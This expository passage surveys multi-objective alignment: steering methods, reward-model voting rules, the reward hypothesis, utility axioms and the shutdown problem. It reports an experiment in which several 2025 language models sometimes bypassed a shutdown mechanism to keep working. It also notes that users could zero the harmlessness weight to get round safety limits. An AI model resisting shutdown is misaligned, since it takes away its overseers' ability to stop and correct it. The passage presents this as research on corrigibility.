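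The first experiment used 1,000 questions, many of them dangerous, and a 2023 model called Alpaca-7B. It had two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 114.05 | 0.513 | – |
| GenARM | 110.66 | 0.506 | 22 |
| PARM | 102.64 | 0.502 | 14 |
| CAGE | 261.26 | 0.795 | 67 |

CAGE's hypervolume is 2.3 times that of the best baseline. The paper's text describes an improvement of more than 200%, but the hypervolume figures give 129%. CAGE needed no training beyond that of GenARM's reward models, but it took three times as long as GenARM to answer.

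The second experiment added humour as a third objective and used 200 questions, with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat as the assistant and GenARM as the only baseline. The grid had 31 preference vectors, three of which put all the weight on one objective. Another 15 split the weight between two objectives, with five splits per pair, from 0.1/0.9 to 0.9/0.1. The other 13 gave some weight to all three, mostly in fairly even proportions.

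| Vectors | Hypervolume, GenARM | Hypervolume, CAGE | Mean inner product, GenARM | Mean inner product, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 7.17 | 7.26 | 0.684 | 0.723 |
| No weight on harmlessness | 1.60 | 2.26 | 0.678 | 0.865 |
| No weight on helpfulness | 1.81 | 1.53 | 0.907 | 0.810 |

The overall gain in hypervolume was only about 1%, far less than in the first experiment, and CAGE did worse than GenARM when the trade-off was between harmlessness and humour. Chen and colleagues suggest that the base model may already be so harmless that the game adds little there. CAGE responded more to the preference vector than GenARM did. It covered the full range of scores seen for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, while GenARM covered 99%, 78% and 92% of those ranges, respectively.

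Chen and colleagues also warn that people could use such steering to get around safety limits. A user could easily try this by setting the weight on harmlessness to zero, so a public product would probably have to restrict the weights that users can choose.

### Vectors that training neglects

A conditioned model may perform poorly on some preference vectors because they were rare in training. When Lee and colleagues sampled vectors mostly from near (0.5, 0.5), the model learned a good range of trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, the range collapsed under the same sampling, and sampling mostly from near the extremes restored it. MAESTRO therefore adjusts the sampling during training to favour vectors whose weighted reward is currently lowest. Low reward is an imperfect guide, since the cause may be a hard objective rather than too little training on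 those vectors. Still, MAESTRO matched or beat three fixed sampling methods on both pairs of objectives.

*Hindsight relabelling*, a shortcut meant to save data, can cause a worse collapse. It changes the stored record of an attempt, replacing the requested vector with one that matches the trade-off the agent actually achieved. The idea comes from tasks with a goal, where a robot that misses its target has still shown how to reach the place where it ended up. But if a simulated hopping robot has to balance speed against energy use and falls over after a few steps, it has not shown the best behaviour for any vector.

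*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, September 2026) tested hindsight relabelling with four algorithms on nine control tasks. Relabelling made performance worse in 19 of the 36 combinations and better in one. In the 19 that got worse, policies abandoned an average of 69% of all possible preference vectors, meaning that the policy's utility for each of those vectors fell below 90% of what training without relabelling achieved.

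On one of the hopping tasks, relabelling half of the records did no harm, but relabelling all of them severely hurt performance. The critic, which estimates future rewards, then learned only about the few trade-offs the robot happened to achieve. Bonin and colleagues switched to a mixture of 75% requested vector and 25% achieved vector, which restored performance in 16 of the 19 cases and cut the abandoned share to 6%, although it made one previously unaffected case worse. All of these tests used simulated control tasks with two or three objectives, so they don't show how often language models suffer the same collapse.

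They also found a simpler error in the standard procedure, which sets negative totals to zero before turning them into weights. An objective that is always negative, such as energy cost, therefore never gets any weight from the achieved result.

### From the weighted sum to the worst objective

Most of these methods aim to maximise a weighted sum, which lets a high score on one objective make up for a very low score on another. Xiong and Singh use a more general function, the weighted p-norm:

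u = (α₁r₁ᵖ + … + αₙrₙᵖ)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1 and weights α that add up to 1.

At p = 1 this is the weighted sum, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the weighted product. As p goes to −∞, it approaches the lowest score, and the weights lose all influence as long as none is zero. With equal weights, the three imaginary assistants get these utilities:

| p | A (90, 40) | B (62, 62) | C (35, 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
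| 1 | 65 | 62 | 62.5 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 62 | 59.3 |
| 0 (product) | 60 | 62 | 56.1 |
| −1 | 55.4 | 62 | 50.4 |
| −∞ | 40 | 62 | 35 |

B overtakes A at a p of about 0.4, so p is also a preference parameter that users would have to choose along with the weights.

The p-norm requires positive scores, and its ranking depends on where zero is set. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the ranking at p = 1, but at p = 0 it puts A ahead of B, by 163.1 to 162. Comparisons don't determine the zero point, so Xiong and Singh must assume that some baseline policy has a known average score on each objective.

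Training is also harder. When p is not 1, the best policy is no longer a simple product of the single-objective policies, so a developer can't just combine policies that are already trained. A developer who trains directly on the p-norm must retrain whenever the weights or p change. Reward models also produce negative scores, and replacing these with zero removes the training signal needed to improve them.

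Xiong and Singh turn the problem into a series of weighted sums. They define a target set of all value vectors with a p-norm of at least c. In each round, they find the direction from the assistant's current average scores to the nearest point in the set, use that direction as the weights for the sum, and mix the experts with MOD.

The formula above gives each answer a utility, while the target set applies to average scores, so this changes the criterion from ESR to SER. A mixture like that of A and C could therefore reach the target.

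With p = 0.5 and equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, seven rounds of the new method brought the assistant to within 0.015 of the target set. Rewarded Soups ended 0.078 away, MOD 0.103, and direct training on the p-norm 1.314. For harmlessness and humour, the new method was about level with MOD, at 0.720 and 0.723 respectively. The new method has an advantage on this measure over MOD and Rewarded Soups, because they maximise a weighted sum, not closeness to the target set.

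### Learning the vector from comparisons

Few users know whether they want a harmlessness weight of 0.3 or 0.5, but their choices can reveal it. If the reward models are already fixed, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(w·(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))).

Suppose one answer is 2 points more helpful than another and 1 point less harmless. A user with equal weights should choose the first answer 62% of the time, and a user with a helpfulness weight of 0.2 should choose it 40% of the time. Xiong and Singh instead ask people which objective differs most between two answers. They infer a higher weight for an objective if people name it more often than the size of the differences would explain.

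*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) instead fixes the weights and learns the rewards. A teacher sees two short stretches of behaviour and a weight vector, and judges which stretch is better under those weights. The method fits a reward vector to these judgments using the formula above, then trains a policy that takes the weights as an input. On an energy-management task and a simulated highway, this policy did better than one trained on the true rewards. But the teacher has to know what weights of 0.3 and 0.7 mean in practice, and many users don't know this.

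*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) allows for several teachers with different priorities and fits a separate reward model to each one's comparisons. A comparison under one set of weights reveals only one combination of the underlying rewards, so the method varies the weights slightly from question to question. A second set of weights determines how much each teacher counts. LEMUR trains policies for a range of these weights and lets the people involved choose, rather than learning the weights from feedback.

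These methods assume that the teacher can always compare two options, or at most is indifferent. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, also let the teacher answer "incomparable", which fits the doubts about completeness described at the start. If δ is the difference between the two options' value vectors, each answer gets a score:

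| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| The first is better | half the sum of δ |
| The second is better | minus half the sum of δ |
| Indifferent | a constant, a |
| Incomparable | γ × √d × (standard deviation of δ's entries) + b |

Here d is the number of objectives, γ is the teacher's sensitivity to conflict, and the probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to its score. Suppose there are two objectives, a = γ = 1, and b = 0. If the first option leads by 3 points on both objectives, the teacher prefers it with 84% probability. If it leads by 3 on one objective and trails by 3 on the other, the teacher answers "incomparable" with 94% probability.

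Fitting such a model is difficult. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly for very large and very small differences has a convex loss function, so a standard algorithm may not find the best fit. Intuitively, when x is large, "incomparable" must be the most likely answer for options that differ by (x, −x) or (−x, x), but halfway between those points the options are equal and "indifferent" must be the most likely answer.

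### A voting rule inside the reward model

Developers often combine comparisons from many people, or about several objectives, and fit one ordinary reward model to all of them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the resulting scores rank answers by Borda count, which here means an answer's average probability of being preferred to the others.

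*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that, in the ideal case of unlimited data and a model that can give each answer any score, the best fit ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average win probability in the data. At the best fit, the average win probability that the model predicts for each answer equals its Borda count, and this predicted average rises with the answer's score.

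This ranking can differ sharply from a ranking by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Suppose 80% of users slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, with a utility of 1 without the information and 0.9 with it. The other 20% need the information, with a utility of 0 without it and 1 with it. Including the grant gives the higher average utility, 0.92 against 0.8, but leaving it out wins 80% of comparisons and gets the higher reward.

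Mixing objectives has a similar effect. Suppose 60% of the comparisons between the three imaginary assistants are about helpfulness and 40% about safety, and the annotators make no mistakes. A then wins 60% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 40%. The composition of the data has taken the place of the weights, perhaps without anyone choosing it. Improving B to (89, 89) would change nothing, because its rank on each objective would stay the same. (In reality, annotators make more mistakes when two options are close, which would help the improved B.)

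Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. It also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, for example by marking down a strong rival to their favourite. Some developers first reduce the comparisons of each pair to a majority vote. Halpern and colleagues point out that this results in a different rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents loss functions that correspond to other voting rules, so that developers can choose the rule deliberately.

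Pooled comparisons may not reveal that annotators disagree systematically. If half the annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, each answer wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. The same happens if the two halves rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, although the compromise is then A instead of B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying such hidden groups requires rankings of at least three answers.

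Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tried this on a dataset that mixes comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Answers on which the two objectives conflict get a wide distribution. A ranking that penalises this uncertainty was much less likely to favour the harmful answers that users obtain by making the two objectives conflict.

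Recording who made each comparison keeps more information. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses LoRe, a method that learns a few reward functions shared by all annotators and a separate weight vector for each annotator. The developer can then add a person by learning only a new vector, and can combine people's preferences with a voting rule that everyone can see.

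## The reward hypothesis and whether one scalar can express every goal

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that one number per step is enough to specify what an agent should do. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, stated this in 2004 as the *reward hypothesis*, which says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single *scalar* reward, rather than a vector. The hypothesis holds unless a designer could reasonably want a ranking of policies on several objectives that no reward function can produce.

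### The exchange of 2021

Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, proposed in *Reward is enough* (2021) that perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities all arise from maximising reward in a rich enough environment. This claim is bolder than the reward hypothesis, which concerns which goals a reward can express. They also hold that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk.

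Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a game of Go, −1 for losing and 0 at every step before the end. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned to balance territory against influence and attack against defence, because each mattered only as far as it helped to win. Many apparent conflicts between objectives may likewise be conflicts between means to a single end, in which case an agent can learn from experience how to trade them off. Silver and colleagues add that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward also solves its special cases, while a method built for a special case, such as handling several objectives, usually doesn't generalise.

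Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that vector rewards are the general case, since a single reward is a vector with one entry. They point out that no weighted sum will favour certain undominated policies, such as those that reach the middle treasures in Deep Sea Treasure, and that no scalar utility represents a lexicographic order. They also argue that an agent that sees only the combined reward learns nothing about its parts, so it has to learn again when priorities change. An agent that has learned about each objective separately can switch almost at once, explain which trade-off it made, and notice when it faces a trade-off that nobody prepared it for. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, and a system that has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production could ask a person or shut down safely.

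Several of these arguments are about good engineering and don't count against the reward hypothesis. A designer can keep the objectives separate for learning and explanation and still rank policies by one number, as the designers of the simulated truck did. The argument from Deep Sea Treasure is also weaker than it looks, because a scalar reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. The submarine could receive a single reward at the end of its trip, equal to the Chebyshev utility of the whole trip. With the weights used earlier, the best policy would then be to go to the treasure worth 50, which no weighted sum ranks first. However, calculating this reward requires knowing how many steps the submarine has taken.

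AlphaZero doesn't show whether one scalar can express every goal, because Go has a single undisputed goal. How much territory to give up for influence is a fact about the game that a program can discover. But someone has to decide how much delay a self-driving car's passenger should accept for a lower risk to a pedestrian, since the car can't discover the answer. Whether a scalar reward can express that decision depends on which conditions the decision satisfies.

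### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when average utility can represent a person's preferences among lotteries. There are four conditions, or axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent. | A judge can neither rank a just sentence against a merciful one nor call them equally good. |
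| Transitivity | If L is at least as good as M, and M as N, then L is at least as good as N. | A designer who ranks models by majority vote over three metrics gets a cycle. |
| Independence | L is at least as good as M exactly when a p chance of L, and otherwise N, is at least as good as a p chance of M, and otherwise N. | Someone prefers a sure million to a gamble, but prefers the gamble when both are unlikely to pay. |
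| Continuity | If L is at least as good as M, and M as N, some lottery between L and N is exactly as good as M. | Someone prefers two dollars to one and one dollar to death, but would accept no risk of death, however small, for the second dollar. |

The theorem states that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some cardinal utility function represents them by its expected value.

The proof constructs the function much as Keeney's analysts did in Mexico City. It assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, every other outcome is exactly as good as some lottery between these two, and its utility is the probability of the best outcome in that lottery. By independence, replacing each outcome in a larger lottery with its equivalent lottery leaves the larger one equally good. Any lottery therefore reduces to one between the best and worst outcomes.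 The chance of the best outcome in the reduced lottery equals the original lottery's average utility, and the lottery with the higher chance is better.

Independence is the axiom people most often break. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between a certain million dollars and a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million, and many of the same people choose the five million gamble. In each choice, 89% of the probability leads to the same result under either option (a million in the first choice, nothing in the second). The remaining 11% offers the same two prospects both times, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11% chance of one million too.

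*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives the usual defence of the axiom. If chance has already decided whether the shared part of the lottery applies, but nobody has told you the result, your choice matters only if the shared part doesn't apply. In that case you are choosing between L and M, so you may as well decide as if it were the only case. People who choose as Allais described can answer that they value the certainty of a million in itself, and that this certainty disappears when one looks at each part of the lottery separately.

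Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) observe in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that objectives with a limit on an average can also violate both independence and continuity. Suppose a company choosing among the three imaginary assistants wants the highest average helpfulness it can get with an average safety score of at least 60. It prefers B (helpfulness 62, safety 62) to A (90, 40), because A misses the limit. Now suppose C (35, 90) handles half the conversations in either case. B and C together average (48.5, 76), while A and C average (62.5, 65). Both pairs meet the limit, so the company now prefers A to B, which violates independence.

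To test continuity, consider another assistant that scores (80, 60), which the company prefers to B. If A handles even a tiny share of this assistant's conversations, the average safety score falls below 60 and the mixture is unacceptable. So no mixture of A and this assistant is exactly as good as B.

The company's goal is reasonable, but no expected utility represents it because the company applies its limit to averages. If it instead applied the limit to each conversation and then averaged the resulting utilities, its preferences would satisfy all four axioms.

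### Harsanyi's theorem

The four axioms don't mention objectives, so they don't determine how to combine several of them. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi showed that one further assumption leaves only the weighted sum. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states the theorem for artificial agents. It assumes that:

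- for each objective i, the ranking of lotteries on that objective alone satisfies the axioms, so it has an expected utility Vᵢ;
- the overall ranking also satisfies the axioms, so it has an expected utility V;
- if two lotteries are equally good on every objective, they are equally good overall.

The last assumption is called *Pareto indifference*. Together, the three imply that

V = c + w₁V₁ + … + wₙVₙ

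for some constant c and weights w₁ to wₙ.

To see why, suppose two lotteries have the same V₁, …, Vₙ. By Pareto indifference, they also have the same V, so V depends only on these n numbers. Now suppose a coin toss, at any odds, decides between two lotteries. Because every Vᵢ is an expected utility, its value for the toss is the average of its values for the two lotteries, weighted by the odds, and the same is true of V. The function that turns V₁, …, Vₙ into V must therefore preserve these averages, and the only functions that do so are weighted sums plus a constant.

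For example, take two objectives whose utilities each run from 0 to 1, and let the outcome that is worst on both have an overall utility of 0. Let w₁ be the overall utility when the first objective is at its best and the second at its worst, and w₂ the overall utility in the reverse case. One fair coin toss gives either the best on both objectives or the worst on both. Another gives the best on one and the worst on the other, with the coin deciding which. Each objective has an expected utility of one half in both tosses, so Pareto indifference makes the tosses equally good overall. Half the utility of the best outcome must then equal half of w₁ + w₂, so the best outcome has a utility of w₁ + w₂, with no interaction between the objectives.

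The same two tosses test for additive independence. Mexico City's Director of Airports preferred the second kind, so the Director's utility function was multiplicative. Such preferences satisfy all four axioms but violate Pareto indifference.

Whether Harsanyi's theorem should persuade a designer therefore depends mostly on that assumption. It is attractive when each objective is a person, because if two policies are equally good for everyone affected, it is hard to say who could complain about either. But when the objectives are aspects of one plan, a single person experiences them all together. That person may reasonably want a good result on one to make up for a bad result on another, and the theorem gives them no reason to change their mind.

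Harsanyi's theorem also applies only to utilities, so it doesn't justify adding raw scores such as benchmark percentages. For access time, for example, the sum must use the client's utility curve, not the number of minutes. Pitis makes a similar point about functions that raise each utility to a power before adding, as the p-norm does. If the inputs and the total are both von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, the power must be 1.

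### What the weights can be

The theorem does not determine the size of the weights. Each Vᵢ has an arbitrary unit, so multiplying Vᵢ by ten and dividing its weight by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. When each objective is a person's utility, the axioms also do not settle how to compare one person's units with another's, as with the friends choosing a holiday.

Pareto indifference also leaves the sign of the weights open. A ranking with a weight of −1 on every objective satisfies it, even though that ranking prefers whatever is worse for everyone. Ruling this out requires the stronger condition that a lottery must be better overall if it Pareto-dominates another, which makes all the weights positive. Pitis chose the weaker assumption to leave room for deviant preferences. If everyone is indifferent except a sociopath, the overall ranking may oppose what the sociopath wants.

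The theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, which leaves a more serious gap when people disagree about facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

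If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each expect 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second policy. But a robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum would never choose that policy. If Alice's weight is w and Bob's is 1 − w, the robot compares 30w for giving Alice everything, 20 for splitting, and 30(1 − w) for giving Bob everything, and none of these numbers depends on the colour. With equal weights, it always splits the cake.

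Critch and Russell prove that as evidence comes in, the weights must shift towards whoever predicted it better. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red. Alice had given this a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.1, so their weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, while splitting it scores 20.

The robot in effect settles a bet between them. That is acceptable for dividing a cake but would be inappropriate in a hospital, where patients could lose priority because they had misjudged something irrelevant to their treatment. Pitis suggests evaluating everyone's interests with one shared set of probabilities, such as the agent's own, at least when the agent is better informed than the people it serves. This restores the weighted sum, but people may then get a policy that they all expect to be worse than another available one.

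### Rewards that depend only on the latest step

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assigns a utility to a whole history, meaning everything the agent observed and did. A designer can always convert this utility into rewards by giving the agent, at each step, the change in the utility of its history so far, but such a reward may depend on the entire past. Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step, so it can express fewer goals.

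Suppose a hospital robot works for two hours and visits either ward 1 or ward 2 each hour. The hospital wants it to visit both wards, in either order. A utility of 1 for visiting both and 0 otherwise represents this goal and satisfies the four axioms. But if a visit to ward 1 always earns r₁ and a visit to ward 2 always earns r₂, visiting both earns r₁ + r₂, which can't exceed the larger of 2r₁ and 2r₂. If one ward earns more, the robot earns the most by going there twice.

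The hospital's goal fails a condition that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call *memorylessness*: the order of two possible futures must not depend on what happened before. After a visit to ward 1, ward 2 is the better next stop, and after a visit to ward 2 it is the worse one. They prove that preferences satisfy memorylessness and the four axioms exactly when each step t has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t), such that

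u(t, then the rest) = r(t) + m(t) × u(the rest).

Even memoryless preferences may therefore need two numbers per step, a reward and a multiplier. In a quiz show where one special round doubles the value of all later points, that round has a multiplier of 2. The multiplier doesn't change which later answers are best, only how much they are worth compared with anything else. For a plain sum of rewards, every multiplier must be 1, which requires a stronger axiom called *additivity*. Additivity implies that one can improve each part of a history separately, without considering the parts already fixed.

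Bowling and colleagues replace memorylessness with a single axiom that also covers discounting. For any step t and any two futures A and B, they require that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. Putting a step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, but it may not reverse the difference or create one where there was none. (They state the axiom in terms of lotteries, without assuming utilities. When γ(t) = 1 and a fair coin decides between A and B, it requires the person not to mind which of the two has the extra step in front of it.) The robot's goal fails this test. A single visit to either ward has a utility of 0, so the two are equally good on their own, but after a visit to ward 1, going to ward 2 is better by 1. No value of γ can turn a difference of 0 into a difference of 1.

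They prove that a Markov reward with discount factors γ(t) represents a person's preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy this axiom and the other four. A designer can therefore check five conditions for a particular goal instead of asking whether the reward hypothesis is true. If a goal fails only the fifth, a Markov reward can often still express it once the agent's observations include more information. For example, if the robot's observations include the ward it visited last, a reward for changing wards produces the right behaviour.

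### Which rankings a Markov reward can reproduce

Whether a reward expresses a goal also depends on what the designer needs it to do. If the designer only needs it to rank one particular policy first, and that policy is deterministic and doesn't depend on the past, a reward of +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other is always enough. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention this as a way to make the hypothesis true, but it is of little use to a designer who doesn't yet know the best policy.

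*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) requires the reward to rank all policies as the designer does. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training may produce. The paper's theorem covers rankings based on the policies' expected total rewards for several objectives. If any Markov reward reproduces such a ranking in a given environment, a weighted sum of the objectives' own rewards does too. The theorem resembles Harsanyi's but needs preferences only over the lotteries that policies can produce in that environment, not over all possible lotteries.

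A Markov reward cannot express the *max-min* objective, which ranks each policy by its lowest score. Suppose the hospital robot now works indefinitely and its two objectives are the shares of its visits that go to each ward. Always visiting ward 1 scores (1, 0), always visiting ward 2 scores (0, 1), and tossing a coin every hour scores (0.5, 0.5). Max-min gives these policies 0, 0 and 0.5. A Markov reward makes the first two tie only if visits to either ward earn the same amount. The coin toss then earns that amount too, so all three policies tie, whereas max-min ranks the coin toss first.

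Skalse and Abate prove that a scalar reward can express max-min only in environments where one objective is never higher than any other, so only that objective matters. They obtain similar results for lexicographic orders, for counting how many objectives reach a threshold, and for maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another.

A reward with more memory can express some of these goals. If the hospital applies max-min to each day separately, the robot can receive its whole reward in the evening, equal to its number of visits to the less-visited ward that day. But if the hospital applies max-min to averages over many days, no reward can express the goal, even one that depends on the complete history. Tossing a coin each morning to choose between ward 1 and ward 2 would then rank above always choosing either ward, which violates the independence axiom.

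Skalse and Abate also contradict what Silver and colleagues wrote about risk. A risk-averse designer might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 or 0 with equal chances. The usual way to model this is to average a curved function of the total reward, but in general no Markov reward ranks policies the same way. A Markov reward also usually cannot express a goal about what the agent could have done, such as the instruction that it should always be *able* to return to where it started.

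An earlier workshop version of the paper was titled *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. That title is too strong if Sutton's wording is taken literally, because his wording doesn't require the reward to depend only on the latest step. But in practice, a reward that depends on a long history is harder to learn from, and designers who assume that a weighted sum of step-by-step rewards can express any goal are mistaken.

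### Objectives with different discount rates

Pitis found a problem that arises even when each objective has a perfectly good Markov reward and the overall utility is a plain sum. Every day, an agent can work or play. A day of play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so its value lies mostly in the present. A day of work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values on the first day:

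| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. If the agent repeats this calculation every day, it gets the same numbers each time and keeps playing. It never starts working, which is the worst plan in the table.

One could avoid this by requiring *dynamic consistency*, meaning that the agent's preferences about tomorrow are the same today as they will be tomorrow. Pitis proves that a Markov reward can't then combine the objectives, because the discount factors conflict. Let V₁ and V₂ be the values of the two objectives, and let V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. Each of the three is a reward for the current step plus a discount factor times the value of what follows. Matching the parts that concern the future gives

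w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ,

where γ is the discount factor of the combined value. If neither weight is zero, γ₁ and γ₂ must both equal γ. With equal discount factors there is no conflict, and the ordinary weighted sum works.

When objectives have unequal discount factors, their weights have to change over time. Pitis multiplies each weight by its objective's discount factor after every step. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Another day of play followed by work is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts working, as it had planned.

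The same solution can be written as a single reward with a discount factor of 0.9. Work then earns 0.3 every day, while play earns 0.5 on the first day, about 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third, so play beats work only on the first day. This reward is no longer Markov, because the same action in the same situation earns a different amount depending on how much time has passed. To account for this, the agent only has to remember one extra number per objective, even when the discount factors depend on what it does.

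A drawback of sticking to the original plan is that the first day's preferences govern the agent forever, even though play matters just as much to it on the hundredth day as on the first. If each day stands for a generation of people, the first generation decides for all the others. Pitis therefore proposes letting the influence of past weights fade. In one example, the agent gradually comes to value play as an occasional break. With no fading, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the first day's standards. When old weights keep 90% of their influence at each step, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. By the same standards, this is worth 3.105, about 3% less.

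### Values that nobody can compare

All of these theorems assume completeness, which some philosophers reject. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who notes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as mass or length. Happiness and justice may likewise lack a common measure. A designer who writes down a reward function rules out such incomparability without arguing for it. Abel and colleagues would keep rewards, but they ask designers to recognize what they are assuming and to stay open to other ways of describing goals.

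*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy where they are at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may have a *preferential gap*, meaning that neither option is better, but the two aren't equally good either. The paper also cites experiments as evidence that people have incomplete preferences, which a utility function can only approximate.

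An obvious reply is that an agent must still choose. The emigrant either leaves or stays, and a car in an emergency either brakes or swerves. Whatever the agent does, an observer could say afterwards that it ranked that option first, so it may seem better to state the exchange rate between objectives openly than to leave it to chance.

The reply shows that an agent needs a way to act, but that doesn't require a complete ranking. Suppose a designer considers any safety weight from 0.45 to 0.6 reasonable, and prefers one assistant to another only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. A (90, 40) and C (35, 90) tie at a weight of 0.524, so the designer prefers neither. If A improves to (91, 41), it scores higher than before on both objectives, but the designer still prefers neither A nor C, because they now tie at 0.533, which is also in the range. Had the designer been indifferent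 between A and C, any improvement to A would have made the designer prefer A. An agent with such incomplete preferences can act by picking any option that no other option beats, or by asking a person to decide.

Incomplete preferences can lead a designer to accept a worse assistant through a series of swaps. The designer might swap the improved A for C, since C is no worse, and later swap C for the original A, since that is no worse than C. But the original A is worse than the improved A on both objectives. The designer can prevent this by refusing any option worse than one already given up, but this requires remembering past choices.

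The reply is therefore most convincing when an agent must act at once and nobody is available to ask. It is less convincing for someone comparing finished agents, who can often leave a pair unranked. A company that has to deploy either A or C can still record that its stated priorities did not decide between them. Giving each agent a single utility score would hide that.

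## The shutdown problem and objectives that come before all others

Some objectives seem too important to give up for any amount of another. A designer may want an agent to let people switch it off, however much useful work it could finish by staying on. An agent that maximises expected utility won't automatically do this, because it can't finish its task after a shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines what kind of utility function would make an agent both obedient and useful.

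In one experiment, researchers gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes bypassed the shutdown mechanism and kept working. Most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority over user messages.

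### Three requirements

In the model that Benavoli and colleagues use, each option combines a shutdown setting (on or off) with a way of doing the task. A person has also given an instruction, either to shut down or to carry on. The agent should meet three requirements:

| Requirement | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| No blocking | staying on after an instruction to shut down |
| No causing | shutting itself down after an instruction to carry on |
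| Independence | preferences about the task that depend on the shutdown setting, or the reverse |

The independence requirement treats shutdown as an emergency stop, whose value doesn't depend on what the agent is working on. With finitely many task results, it makes the utility additive:

u = g(setting) + v(task result).

(Two objectives normally have to meet the Thomsen condition too, but it holds automatically when one of them has only two levels.)

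No fixed g can meet the other two requirements. If g is higher for "on", the agent blocks shutdowns, and if it is higher for "off", the agent causes them. If g is the same for both, the agent picks whichever setting gives the better task result. So g has to depend on the instruction, for example by giving γ points for following it and 0 for disobeying. The agent then always obeys if γ is larger than the difference between the best and worst task results.

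An agent may fail to learn this function from people's comparisons. If the data don't record which instruction applied, the agent learns to prefer whichever setting people preferred more often, and breaks one of the requirements. Even if the data record this, with too few examples the agent may obey in some situations and not in others. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building γ into the agent and learning only v.

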